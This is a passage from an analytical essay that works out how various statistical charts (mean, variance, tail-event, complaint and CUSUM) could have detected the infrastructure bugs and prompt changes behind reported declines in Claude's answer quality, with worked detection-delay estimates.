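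When the affected share is small, the information from the variance is roughly p²d⁴/4, while the information from the mean is p²d²/2. The ratio between them is therefore

variance information / mean information ≈ d²/2

By this approximation, the variance provides about four and a half times as much information as the mean at a drop of 3 standard deviations, the same amount at a drop of about 1.4, and half as much at a drop of 1. The affected share cancels out if it is small, so the operator can use this comparison without knowing how many requests a fault will reach.

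Both kinds of information grow with the square of the affected share. Under the logarithmic rule, halving the share quadruples the delay, which is why finding the affected group shortens the delay so much.

### A three-point fall in a pass rate

For the prompt line of April 2026, Anthropic gives neither the original score nor the kind of scoring. Suppose the evaluation consists of coding tasks that either pass or fail, and the pass rate falls from 60% to 57%. The information per task is

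0.57 × ln(0.57/0.60) + 0.43 × ln(0.43/0.40) ≈ 0.00186 nats

With an ARL0 of 100,000 tasks, the logarithmic rule gives a delay of about 6,200 tasks, and a tuned threshold cuts this to about 2,300. If "3%" means 3% of the original score, the pass rate falls only to 58.2%, and the logarithmic rule gives a delay of about 17,000 tasks.

A variance chart would add nothing, because the variance of pass-or-fail results depends only on the pass rate. A tail-event chart wouldn't help either, because each result is already a yes or a no.

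Testing this change before release would be faster and wouldn't require a CUSUM, since the engineers know exactly when the change will happen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall at the 5% level, they would need about 4,200 tasks for each prompt if the two sets of results were independent. If they ran both prompts on the same tasks and only 10% of the results differed between prompts, about 860 tasks would be enough. The evaluation must still contain the kind of task that the new prompt makes worse, and Anthropic's first set apparently didn't.

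Outside estimates differed widely. Nolan cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. For a pass rate that fell by the same proportion, from 60% to about 32%, the logarithmic rule gives a detection delay of only 70 tasks. The article also cites the firm Veracode, which found security flaws in 52% of tasks with the newest Claude model and 51% with an older one. Those figures compare different models, so they are not evidence that one product got worse over time.

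### Where a variance chart would have helped

Of the six faults, the misrouting and the bug in the token shortcut are the best candidates for a variance chart, because both could ruin some answers and leave most others unchanged. The operator would need to chart individual scores or the variance within each hour, since hourly averages hide most of the change.

Fixed prompts are particularly well suited to detecting the shortcut bug, because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose repeated scores for one prompt have 0.4 times the standard deviation of live scores, as in Żatuchin's data on brand recommendations. An answer that is one standard deviation worse on live traffic is then 2.5 standard deviations below that prompt's usual score. By the rule above, the variance provides about three times as much information as the mean on fixed prompts, but only half as much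 as the mean on live traffic. The prompts would have to run on production servers at ordinary traffic levels, because the bug depended on the batch size.

A unit test, which checks one piece of code at a time, might have found the same bug without any monitoring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a developer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of such tests. A test could have caught the bug by comparing the shortcut's list of tokens with an exact calculation at one of the batch sizes that triggered the error.

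For the misrouting, a tail-event chart is better if the affected answers were very bad, and a joint chart is safer if the operator doesn't know how bad they were. The stray characters need their own tail-event chart. A short program can flag every answer that contains a script the user didn't use or ask for, and it needs very little compute and no grader. Suppose such answers normally make up 1 in 10,000 and a fault raises that to 1 in 1,000. With 10 million requests a day and one false alarm every 90 days, the logarithmic rule gives a delay of about 14,700 requests, or two minutes.

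The lower effort setting probably made answers slightly worse across most of the traffic, so a mean chart would have been the natural choice. But Anthropic already knew that medium effort scored slightly lower. It had misjudged how much users cared. Charting how many users switched back to high effort would have been misleading, because most kept the new default even as complaints came in.

### When the score itself is wrong

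The deleted reasoning is the hardest of the six faults to detect from the quality of individual answers. An answer may look sensible on its own even though the model is repeating work it did ten minutes earlier. The operator would need to score whole sessions and chart the idle ones separately. Suppose 5% of sessions have been idle for an hour and their scores fall by 1 standard deviation. By the logarithmic rule, a mean chart of all sessions would need about 9,200 sessions to detect the drop. A chart of only the idle sessions would need 23, which would take about 460 sessions in total to collect.

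An even better statistic, available in the serving system, was the share of turns that couldn't reuse a stored copy of the earlier conversation. Claude Code normally reuses this copy to save money, and the bug prevented it from doing so on every turn. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. If that share rose from 5% to 95% in the affected sessions, a CUSUM would raise an alarm after about five turns. Similarly, a count of short requests arriving at the long-context servers would have shown the misrouting directly, without anyone grading an answer.

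Users can also measure how the model works rather than what it produces. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching the code before editing it towards editing first. An operator could record whether the model had read the relevant file before each edit, and run the refusal chart on that flag. Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

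An operator can also chart complaints, which cover problems nobody thought to measure. Suppose users mark 1% of ordinary answers as bad and 10% of misrouted ones. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.07%, and the logarithmic rule gives a delay of about 450,000 requests. When 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 2.4%, and the delay is about 1,500 requests. This may be why users' reports looked like normal variation in early August but not at the end of the month. News coverage and other users' complaints can also raise the rate, so an alarm would not prove that the model had got worse. But the chart's estimate of when the change began could have pointed to 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change.
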